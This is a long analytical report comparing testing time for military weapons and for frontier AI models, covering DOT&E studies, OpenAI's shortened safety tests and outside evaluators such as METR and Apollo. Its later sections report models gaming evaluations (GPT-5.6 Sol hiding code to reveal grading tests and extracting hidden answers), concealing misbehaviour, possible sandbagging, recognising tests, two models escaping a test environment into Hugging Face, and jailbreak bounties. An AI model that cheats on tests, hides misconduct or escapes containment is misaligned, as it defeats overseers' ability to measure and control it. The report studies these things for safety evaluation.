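Problems in running the tests, such as faulty instruments or a lack of test equipment, were never the only reason for a delay, though an earlier study of 67 programs found one exception. An Army system's test slipped by a year because the unit that was to carry it out had been deployed. Gilmore describes that study in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* and estimates that operational testing costs an average of 0.65% of a program's total budget.

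DOT&E concluded that fixing problems, rather than testing, causes delays. The distinction is sensible, but the office was judging its own value, and Gilmore was its director at the time. Both studies also selected programs that were already in trouble, so they cannot show how often testing delays a typical program, or what a shorter test would have missed.

The statistics on the length of delays are also weaker than the 2014 report suggests. It says that problems discovered in testing significantly affect how long a delay lasts, but the p-value was 0.11 for problems found in operational testing and above 0.30 for those found in developmental testing. Only the manufacturing and software category had a statistically significant effect at the usual threshold of 0.05.

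GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) is a more independent check. DOT&E had overseen 454 programs in five years, and military officials named 42 that had serious disputes with it over testing. GAO studied ten of the most significant disputes and found that DOT&E had valid and substantive concerns in every one. Resolving the disputes had limited effects on cost and schedule in seven cases, but involved hundreds of millions of dollars in two others. Some military officials still thought that DOT&E had demanded more testing than necessary, and GAO's finding that the concerns were valid does not establish whether the tests were worth their cost.

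GAO also explains that when a program is late or over budget, its managers see a smaller or later test as a reasonable way to recover, as the Osprey's managers did. This confounds comparisons between programs, because the ones that cut their tests tend to be already in trouble.

DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* reports that a cut in the scope of early tests of the Navy's AARGM missile limited what testers found. The Navy began the full operational evaluation in 2010 and stopped it after seven mission failures in three months. But the Navy had reduced the early tests partly because it already knew the missile had faults. A missile with known faults would probably have failed often in 2010 whatever the early tests had covered, so it is hard to say how much the cut contributed to the failures.

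### What half the test time costs

For reliability, engineers have a formula that puts a number on the loss from a shorter test. In the 1960s James Duane of General Electric noticed a pattern in machines that engineers tested, repaired and improved. The average time between failures grew as a power of the total test time. SaRS's *Reliability Growth Models* writes the relationship as

M = K × T^α

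Here T is the total number of hours tested, and M is T divided by the number of failures so far. K depends on the product, and α measures how quickly the product improves. Larry Crow later turned Duane's pattern into a statistical model in which failures occur at random but at a falling rate. M includes early failures whose causes engineers have since removed, so it understates the product's reliability at the end of the test. The expected time between failures at that point is M/(1 − α).

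Suppose that a radio fails ten times in its first 100 hours of testing and that α is 0.3.

| Hours tested | Failures so far | Time between failures at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 14 hours |
| 500 | 31 | 23 hours |
| 1,000 | 50 | 29 hours |

A radio tested for 500 hours instead of 1,000 runs about 19% less time between failures. Its chance of getting through a ten-hour mission without failing is 65% instead of 70%. This loss is modest, and further testing also brings slow gains, since doubling the time between failures would take ten times as much testing.

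The loss is larger for products that improve faster. The command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied had an α of about 0.5, so halving the test would shorten the time between failures by about 29%. The K/t rule described earlier corresponds to an α of 1, so halving the test would halve the time between failures.

The formula counts test hours, but the improvement comes from repairs. If engineers ran the radio for 1,000 hours without fixing anything, it would be no more reliable at the end. A rushed schedule can therefore reduce reliability by more than the 19% calculated earlier. If the team also had less time to diagnose each failure, and α fell to 0.2, the radio would run for only 17 hours between failures after 500 hours of testing, 40% less than with the full test.

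The military also tests weapons to find out whether they are reliable enough. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) says perceived urgency often leads the military to field systems that have not demonstrated adequate reliability. In a DOT&E survey of 90 programs, 44% of those in initial operational tests met their reliability targets, compared with 57% in follow-on tests, after the weapons had entered service. The survey does not separate the effect of extra time from the effects of upgrades or easier targets.

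Some reliability targets would take a very long test to confirm. The Air Force originally wanted a new radar to run for an average of 720 hours between critical failures. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 2,160 hours without a failure, or 90 days of continuous running. Three radars running at once could accumulate those hours in 30 days. The Air Force later lowered the target to 495 hours, after DOT&E questioned whether the radar's mission required that much reliability.

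A short test is much better at exposing a poor product than at establishing that a good one is safe. If the radar failed every 72 hours on average, testers would expect about ten failures in the first 30 days and could reject it with confidence. DOT&E similarly notes that testers need much less testing to show that a system falls well short of its target.

### The 2025 staff cut

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said in the order that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that the law did not require.

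The cut left fewer outsiders to object when a service proposes to drop part of a test. It did not directly shorten any test, because the services run the tests themselves. In the early 2010s DOT&E oversaw an average of about 315 programs a year. With that workload, each of the 46 remaining people would oversee about seven. DOT&E can shorten the list of programs it oversees, but then some weapons would lose its independent review. GAO's ten cases suggest that losing this review would matter, although GAO chose them from the most serious disputes and routine oversight may achieve less.

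DOT&E's reports will be a poor guide to the effect of the cut. A drop in the number of problems they list could mean that weapons have improved, that the office covers fewer programs, or that its staff have less time to look. The rate of failures per hour of use in service would be better evidence, but that data takes years to collect, and most of the weapons that troops were using in late 2026 had finished operational testing before the cut.

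## OpenAI's testing time from GPT-4 to o3

No public office recorded OpenAI's model tests the way DOT&E records weapons tests. The evidence comes from insiders who talked to journalists, often anonymously, and from system cards, which OpenAI publishes with its models to report tests and risks. The best-known claim is from April 2025, when Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Her article, reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025), draws on eight people familiar with the company's testing. They blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

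The figures that people quote from this period describe different kinds of test.

| Model and release | Testing | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Red-teaming by about 50 outside experts | 6 months | Testers and OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Catastrophic-risk tests | 1 week | Insiders; OpenAI confirmed it |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teaming by over 100 outsiders, mostly of voice features | about 16 weeks, partly after launch | OpenAI |
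| o3, April 2025 | Safety checks by "some testers" | under a week | Anonymous insiders |
| o3, April 2025 | Tests of independent action by METR, a nonprofit | 15 days | OpenAI |

### Six months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Testing took up only part of that time. Fortune (2023) described the period as six months of "fine tuning for safety and ease-of-use", meaning further training to improve the model's behavior.

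The Financial Times interviewed more than a dozen of the outside experts for *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023). Each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, which suggests that the outside experts together spent 500 to 2,000 hours, not counting OpenAI's own staff. Twenty people working eight-hour days could do that much testing in three to 13 days.

The long testing period gave OpenAI time to act on what the experts found. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, then used it to propose a new nerve agent and find somewhere to make it. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses, got unexpectedly detailed help with a cyberattack. OpenAI retrained the model in response to the red team's findings, and Kahn and other security testers noticed that its answers became considerably safer over the months. A team with only a week can report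 a problem like the one White found, but it probably can't check a retrained model.

Even so, much of this work was on versions that the public never used. The experts had early versions and versions with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, 2023, four days before release, after testing similar versions. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, did not have access to the final model, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems than the versions it had.

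### One week for GPT-4o

In late 2023 OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon. GPT-4o was the first big release under it. In July 2024 the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) cited three people who said safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by company leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

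A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took a week. The team member said that this was enough time to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed", and that the team had afterwards agreed not to do it again. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but admitted that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. Everyone agrees that the tests took a week, but they dispute whether that was adequate.

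The team had prepared by rehearsing before the model was ready and scheduling human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The outside experts on GPT-4 would have cost $50,000 to $200,000 at the $100 an hour that most of Murgia's interviewees received, so OpenAI may have paid for at least as much skilled work in the single week. The team had also agreed with executives that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests found anything alarming, which made it easier to act on a bad result. But rehearsals could not help the internal advisory group that had to interpret the scores, and the team warned the group that it would have little time.

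GPT-4o scored low in three of the four risk categories and medium in persuasion, according to Neowin's *Inside GPT-4o*, and the policy allowed release with those scores. OpenAI published its full account only in August, almost three months after the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) also describes the much longer red-teaming of the voice features, some of which the company held back in May. In rare cases during testing, the model began imitating the user's voice, and OpenAI built a filter to stop it.

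### Days for o3

o3 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Criddle wrote shortly before its release that some testers had less than a week with it. One person testing it called the hurry "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

According to the system card that OpenAI (2025) published with o3, METR had 15 days, so at least one outside group had longer. This is compatible with Criddle's figure, which was for "some testers". OpenAI also ran automated tests on intermediate versions throughout o3's training, and again on the launch candidates. Its own testing therefore lasted longer than any outside tester had, though OpenAI does not say how many hours its staff spent on it.

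Criddle's sources also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training, and then kept improving the model. A former member of the technical staff called it bad practice to test one version and release another. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. But OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, for an earlier model, reports results for a "near-final" checkpoint and warns that the performance of the model in use may vary.

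The final round of automated tests on o3 partly addresses the complaint, because it would have shown a drop or jump in scores between the checkpoint and the launch candidate. It didn't cover the slower work people did by hand. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and launch candidates, but METR spent its 15 days testing the early checkpoints.

### Customized models

A criminal or hostile state with the right access could fine-tune a model, for example by training it further on virology data. According to a summary in the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the original Preparedness Framework called for tests on models fine-tuned for dangerous abilities.

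Criddle reported that OpenAI had run fine-tuning tests only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the safety report for o3-mini gives a fine-tuned result only for GPT-4o, on one biological task. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised OpenAI for being the only company to commit to such tests, but found little evidence that it was keeping the commitment. OpenAI told Criddle that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning tests and that its methods were the best it could manage.

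OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version of o3, which it had trained to answer even unsafe requests. This test shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but not what it could do after further training on specialist data.

OpenAI changed the policy the day before it released o3. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions testing fine-tuning if the company plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone who has them can use to retrain it. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report Adler's objection that the new version no longer requires tests of fine-tuned models in general. The change makes some sense because outsiders have much less freedom to retrain a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. But somebody could steal the weights, and the old tests also gave early warning of what later models might do.

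OpenAI ran fine-tuning tests for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released in August 2025. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) explains that OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. A deadline like this rules out some tests, such as a long laboratory study. Criddle's sources said the cost of outside experts, special data sets, engineers and computing power was also an obstacle to customized testing, and a longer testing period would not have removed it.

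### How much automation can replace

OpenAI told Criddle that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened its testing. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". In its 2025 framework, OpenAI argues that frequent releases need "scalable evaluations", automated tests required for every covered model. Slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, follow if the internal advisory group asks for them.

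This argument is strong for tests that already exist. OpenAI had o3 attempt each of more than 100 hacking challenges 16 times, which is more than 1,600 attempts. Computers can run these in parallel, so extra weeks would add little.

The argument is weaker when the existing tests have become too easy. All the models OpenAI tested on a set of 350 virology questions, including the year-old GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. OpenAI also acknowledged that another of its biology tests was close to saturation, the point at which models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Someone then has to write a harder test, and experts have to take it first to provide a human score for comparison.

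This mattered for o3 because the result was close. OpenAI concluded that o3 had not reached its "High" risk threshold for biology, but that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A quick automated test is enough to clear a model far below a threshold, but the decision about a model near it depends on the slow work that automation replaces least well.

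### Dangerous capabilities found after two months

One person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. This is the closest these accounts come to data on how discoveries accumulate over time. Suppose testers had the same chance of finding a particular capability each day and found it on day 60. The best single estimate of that daily chance is then one in 60, which gives a 7-day test an 11% chance of finding the capability. Because this estimate rests on one observation, the 95% interval for the 7-day chance is wide, from 0.3% to 35%.

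Even that range relies on too many assumptions. The source was anonymous, was recalling events from more than two years earlier, and did not name the capabilities. People also tend to remember the discoveries that came late. If the outside experts made the discoveries and spread their hours evenly, each had worked for only about three to 13 hours two months in. The delay could also have occurred because a new checkpoint was more capable than the last, or because somebody connected the model to new tools, as White did.

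The biggest difficulty is that testers in 2022 were still working out what to test. A test can take two months to invent and then an afternoon to run on the next model. The recollection is therefore better evidence about new kinds of capability than about familiar ones. o3 had some new ones, since it could search the web, run code and analyze images in the middle of its reasoning. It is reasonable to worry that testers with a few days missed something, but we can't tell how much from the recollection about GPT-4.

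### Tracing harm to the shorter tests

Tracing a later harm to a shortened test requires showing that the missing testing would probably have revealed the problem and that OpenAI would have acted on it. In lawsuits filed in 2025, families of people who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week. The week of testing that the Washington Post described was for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons. Another month of those tests would have revealed little about how the model responds to a suicidal person over hundreds of messages. The families' argument is stronger if the launch date also cut short other tests or discouraged anyone from designing a test of long conversations.

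The overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is not evidence about that week either, because it was a separate version released 11 months later.

OpenAI knew of at least one flaw in o3 before releasing it. On a set of questions about people, o3 gave made-up answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI published both figures and said more research was needed to understand the cause. Longer testing could hardly have made the company more aware of the problem, though a later release might have given it time for that research.

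### Testing in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a 2026 case in which staff with limited access to a model built for long tasks saw it fail in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use. The paper does not give the length of the original tests, so we cannot compare the case with GPT-4 and o3 on testing time. But internal use exposed the model to real work before public release, which is part of what Mozilla gets from its test channels.

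Longer testing of very capable models can also be dangerous. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that in July two models, the new GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Extra weeks of testing would give such models more chances to escape unless the developer first secured the test environment.

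## What outside evaluators produced in windows of days or weeks

External evaluators have left better records than OpenAI's anonymous insiders. Several have published when they had access to a model, what they tested, and what they could not do. Most of these reports come from METR, the nonprofit that tested o3's ability to act independently. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people, and SecureBio tests whether they could help someone misuse biology. The British and American governments also test models before release, through the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

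### The documented windows

Most of the figures up to April 2026 come from miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and METR reports. An AI model did the research for the post, and miclchen made spot checks and corrections, so errors could remain. The figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the two September 2026 models come directly from METR.

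| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | most of the work in one week |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks of work; first access four weeks before release |
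| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo | under a week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | one week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | one week |
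| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Some of these figures give the time an evaluator had access, and others give the time it spent working. The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI was counting working days. GPT-5 is the only one of these models that an evaluator could access at least 20 business days before release, the period that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most tests.

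None of the rows gives tester-hours. Microsoft's red team also tested GPT-5, with more than 70 experts over several weeks, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it is not really an outside evaluator, but the example shows how much the amount of work done in a few weeks can vary.

### What evaluators could not finish

METR had six days to test o1-preview and 12 to test the smaller o1-mini. It found that neither did better than the best public model it had already tested, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities. Small improvements to the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Another week of work on the scaffold would therefore probably have raised the scores further.

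US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two government institutes were then known, similarly described their results for the full o1 model as preliminary and partial, and warned that tests of an updated version might turn out differently.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that failed. They give reasons for this but no measurements of how much evaluators miss. They also assume that an evaluator's staffing stays constant, so that a longer window always means more hours of expert work.

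METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model OpenAI built for programming, gives the fullest account of how an evaluator spent its time. METR got one checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI said the second checkpoint would be the final one. On November 12, it told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

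Unless the report says otherwise, its results date from after the bug notice. Any of those results in the preliminary version therefore came from about two days of testing, and METR published the final version a week after the notice. METR could still use the earlier days to set up its tests and read failed attempts, but it had much less time for the final measurements than the two weeks in the table.

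METR's main measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5.

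More attempts at the same tasks would not have narrowed that interval much, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Letting the model use more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) would not have changed the result much either. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, and the gains were modest after the first 5 million.

Other parts of the work needed more staff time. METR could not run two alternative scaffolds on exactly the same tasks as its own scaffold, so it could compare them only roughly, and both seemed to do worse. It examined the model's written reasoning in 81 transcripts and hoped to cover all its main tests in future. An automated monitor flagged seven of the transcripts it checked as possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind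 of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could have missed a real one.

METR also had too few long tasks. It tried the model on only two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at both, which is useful evidence of a limit.

By 2026 this shortage had become a bigger problem. That June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident judgment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.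 In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

METR has partly made up for this by using more of the developers' own evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. METR supplemented this with its own tests over 10 business days. This is a sensible use of a short window, but it makes METR's conclusion depend more on the company it is assessing.

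For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had 10 business days and used five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not assess the model's alignment and said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that external testing was "consistent with" the company's own conclusion about the model's AI research abilities. This does not contradict METR's account, but someone who read only the system card could easily think METR had checked more than it had.

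### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on February 5, which left at most eight working days after the second checkpoint. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing time was shorter than the time between those dates.

Apollo gave no formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card, the experiments Apollo wanted would have taken "a significant amount of time" to develop. This is the clearest case in this period of an evaluator linking a missing result to the time its work would need.

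Apollo already had tests for deception that it could have run in a few days, but good results on such tests are hard to interpret. Charnock and colleagues note that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception the previous September, Apollo was concerned that the model might be behaving well because it recognized the tests. If Apollo had the same worry about Opus 4.6, it would have needed new experiments rather than more runs of its old tests.

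Apollo's decision was probably more useful than a hurried report of a few clean tests, which could have given false reassurance. By refusing publicly, Apollo at least let readers know that the evidence was missing. The refusal did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model 12 days after Apollo first saw it, and the system card does not suggest that Anthropic considered waiting for the experiments.

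The case doesn't show that a longer window would have revealed a flaw. Apollo might have spent two months on new experiments and found nothing wrong, or still been unable to tell whether the model behaved well only because it recognized the test.

Two other outside evaluators, the UK institute and CAISI, did test Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) published a review of the report in March. That review examined Anthropic's reasoning and evidence after the model was in use, so it could not replace the experiments Apollo had in mind.

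### GPT-5 and the reasons for a low score

METR first got access to GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1, and published its report on August 7, the day OpenAI released the model. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, well below the level it considered dangerous.

A low score can be misleading if the model is underperforming on purpose, some of the tasks are broken, or the developer knows a better way to prompt the model but hasn't mentioned it. METR used part of its three weeks to look into these possibilities.

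METR had an AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). This review helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and uncovered many cases of cheating that would have inflated its score. METR also sent OpenAI a new "assurance checklist" of questions about facts that only the developer could know. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

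Three months later, METR used the checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to ask OpenAI questions such as whether it had trained the model to hide its reasoning and whether it knew of any technique that would drastically improve the scores. OpenAI took five days to answer the most critical questions. In a one-week window, that delay would have left METR only two days to follow up. METR had not independently verified the answers and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

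METR also looked for broken tasks by reading the failed attempts of GPT-5 and its successor, and in November it identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the estimates for both models by about 28%, which would bring GPT-5's to nearly three hours. METR warned that this correction is biased because it looked for mistakes only in tasks the models had failed. The correction did not change METR's view of the risk.

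Longer access probably helped METR evaluate GPT-5, because the checklist and the review of the model's reasoning go beyond running a standard set of tests. But METR repeated both within two weeks in November, when it no longer had to invent them. Both methods also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. An evaluator who had three months of access but could not see the model's reasoning could have run many more tasks and still had little idea whether the model was trying.

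The November report did have a narrower scope. METR had considered whether GPT-5 might sabotage work at OpenAI but chose not to assess this for the later model. It said that deciding which kinds of sabotage to cover was getting harder and that a convincing answer might require much closer work with the developer, but it did not cite the shorter window as a reason.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270

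METR could not get a reliable measurement in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, even though OpenAI gave it unusually good access: the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, instructions for setting up OpenAI's own programming scaffold, and updated answers to METR's questionnaire.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats cheating attempts, as the table shows. The table also includes the results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

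| How METR treats cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 2 hours 42 minutes | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leaves the attempt out | not reported | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As a success | 3 hours 50 minutes | over 270 hours |

For the older model, METR found 14 real cases of cheating in 385 attempts, and the choice of how to count them changed the estimate by about an hour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval for the middle estimate runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, because leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

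If evaluators count a cheating attempt as a failure, they can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. If they count it as a success, they credit the model with work it did not do, although finding the loophole may take considerable skill.

More days could have helped METR close the loopholes it found and rerun those tasks. The model might then have found other loopholes, and METR would still have needed more long tasks. Running the existing tasks twice as many times would have left the range almost as wide, because the disagreement is about how to interpret the attempts.

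METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This is plausible, but it means METR's own tests contributed little to its main conclusion.

The evaluation also found behavior that a capability score doesn't measure. METR saw the model cheat and reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model had concealed misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these problems, but warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, no ordinary pre-release evaluation could rule this out because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems,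 which a longer testing window alone would not provide.

### Whether longer windows go with more findings

The METR cases up to late 2025 seem to favor longer windows, but the 2026 cases don't fit that pattern. After six days with o1-preview, METR could not say how capable the model might be, while after two or three weeks with the GPT-5 models it could give a ceiling and defend it. METR later had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than to any of the earlier models, but its measurement was much less certain. It does not give the length of that window, so the case isn't evidence for or against longer testing.

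The documented windows are also too few and too similar to show whether longer testing finds more problems. METR has eight rows in the table, and with so few cases, a correlation between window length and findings would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The windows run from three working days to about four weeks, so even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence of how findings differ between a week and the six months that outsiders had with GPT-4.

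The findings are also hard to count. METR's reports mostly give an estimate of ability and a judgment about risk, which can't be added up like bugs in a browser. A longer test might make the estimate more accurate without revealing any new flaws. With extra time, evaluators can also rule out a finding, for example by discovering that an alarming result came from a faulty test.

Developers and evaluators choose what to publish. miclchen points out that many models had outside tests of undisclosed duration, and some disclosures are vague. Google, for example, reported only that external groups had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". The contents of the reports may also be selective. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. METR says OpenAI's review did not change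 its conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

As with other products, riskier models may get longer tests. Here, that would make longer windows look more productive than they are. Later models are also more capable and better at recognizing tests, and their evaluators have better tools and more cooperation from developers. A longer window can also mean that testing starts on an earlier checkpoint, and Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly during 20 business days of testing.

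### Retesting the same checkpoint

A better comparison would keep the model fixed and vary only the testing. An evaluator would test a checkpoint for a week before release and file a dated list of its findings. The developer would keep that checkpoint available, and a second team, which had not seen the list or any public reports about the model, would test it for two months. Judges who did not know which team had made each finding would then decide which findings were distinct, how serious each was, and whether it would have justified delaying the release.

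The overlap between the two lists would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams had missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 30, with 10 in common. The second team has then found 83% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 83% of all the flaws, the total is about 36, and the first team found a third of them in its week. The true total would probably be higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws.

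Evaluators could separate the effect of calendar time from the effect of total tester-hours by varying both. Twelve people working for one week and three people working for four weeks each put in 480 tester-hours, if everyone works 40 hours a week. A difference between those two groups would reflect the extra calendar time or the size of the team. Evaluators could measure what extra hours add by including a third group of 12 people working for four weeks. All the groups would need the same access to the model's reasoning and the same information from the developer.

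Researchers would learn little about the most serious flaws unless the experiment covered many models. If the extra weeks revealed a reason to delay release in one model out of ten, researchers would have to test 29 models for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, so one evaluator could hardly test that many alone. Less serious flaws are more common, so researchers would get an answer about them sooner. Models with published weights would be the easiest to start with, because nobody can alter or withdraw the version that the first team tested.

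No evaluator appears to have published a comparison of this kind for a leading AI model, but METR has come close in two cases. In January 2026 it remeasured older models with a larger set of tasks and new testing software. METR (2026) reports that its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5, to about three and a half hours, and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The increase for GPT-5 is smaller than the uncertainty METR gave for the similar GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also came from changing the tasks and software, so it doesn't show what METR would have found by using its old methods for longer.

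Claude Mythos 5.2 is a closer match because METR assessed the same snapshot twice. METR (2026) recorded its first view on September 23, using API access (which let it send the model tasks) and some information from Anthropic. It thought the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR then included the snapshot in an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information. The second assessment covered a wider question and used different evidence, so a change in METR's view could not be attributed to time alone.

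METR also measures public models after their release, which could provide data for a proper retest. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay those measurements or lead METR to skip some models. In September 2026 alone, METR completed pre-release work on three Anthropic models. With that workload, it would need extra staff or money to retest a model.

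## How quickly testers find flaws in AI models and safeguards

External evaluators usually publish how many days they had access to a model, but rarely how many hours they worked. Tests of safeguards, the filters and training meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, are often better documented. Some testers have published how many hours people spent trying to defeat a safeguard and how many of them succeeded. These figures are the closest AI testing has to a measured curve of flaws found over time.

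A jailbreak is an input that gets past a safeguard. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across a range of forbidden requests, because someone who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request.

### A two-month bounty and a one-week challenge

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two large human tests of filters that check users' questions to its Claude models and the models' answers. The first was a bounty program that offered independent testers up to $15,000 to make a prototype answer ten forbidden questions with a single method. None of them succeeded in the two months they had.

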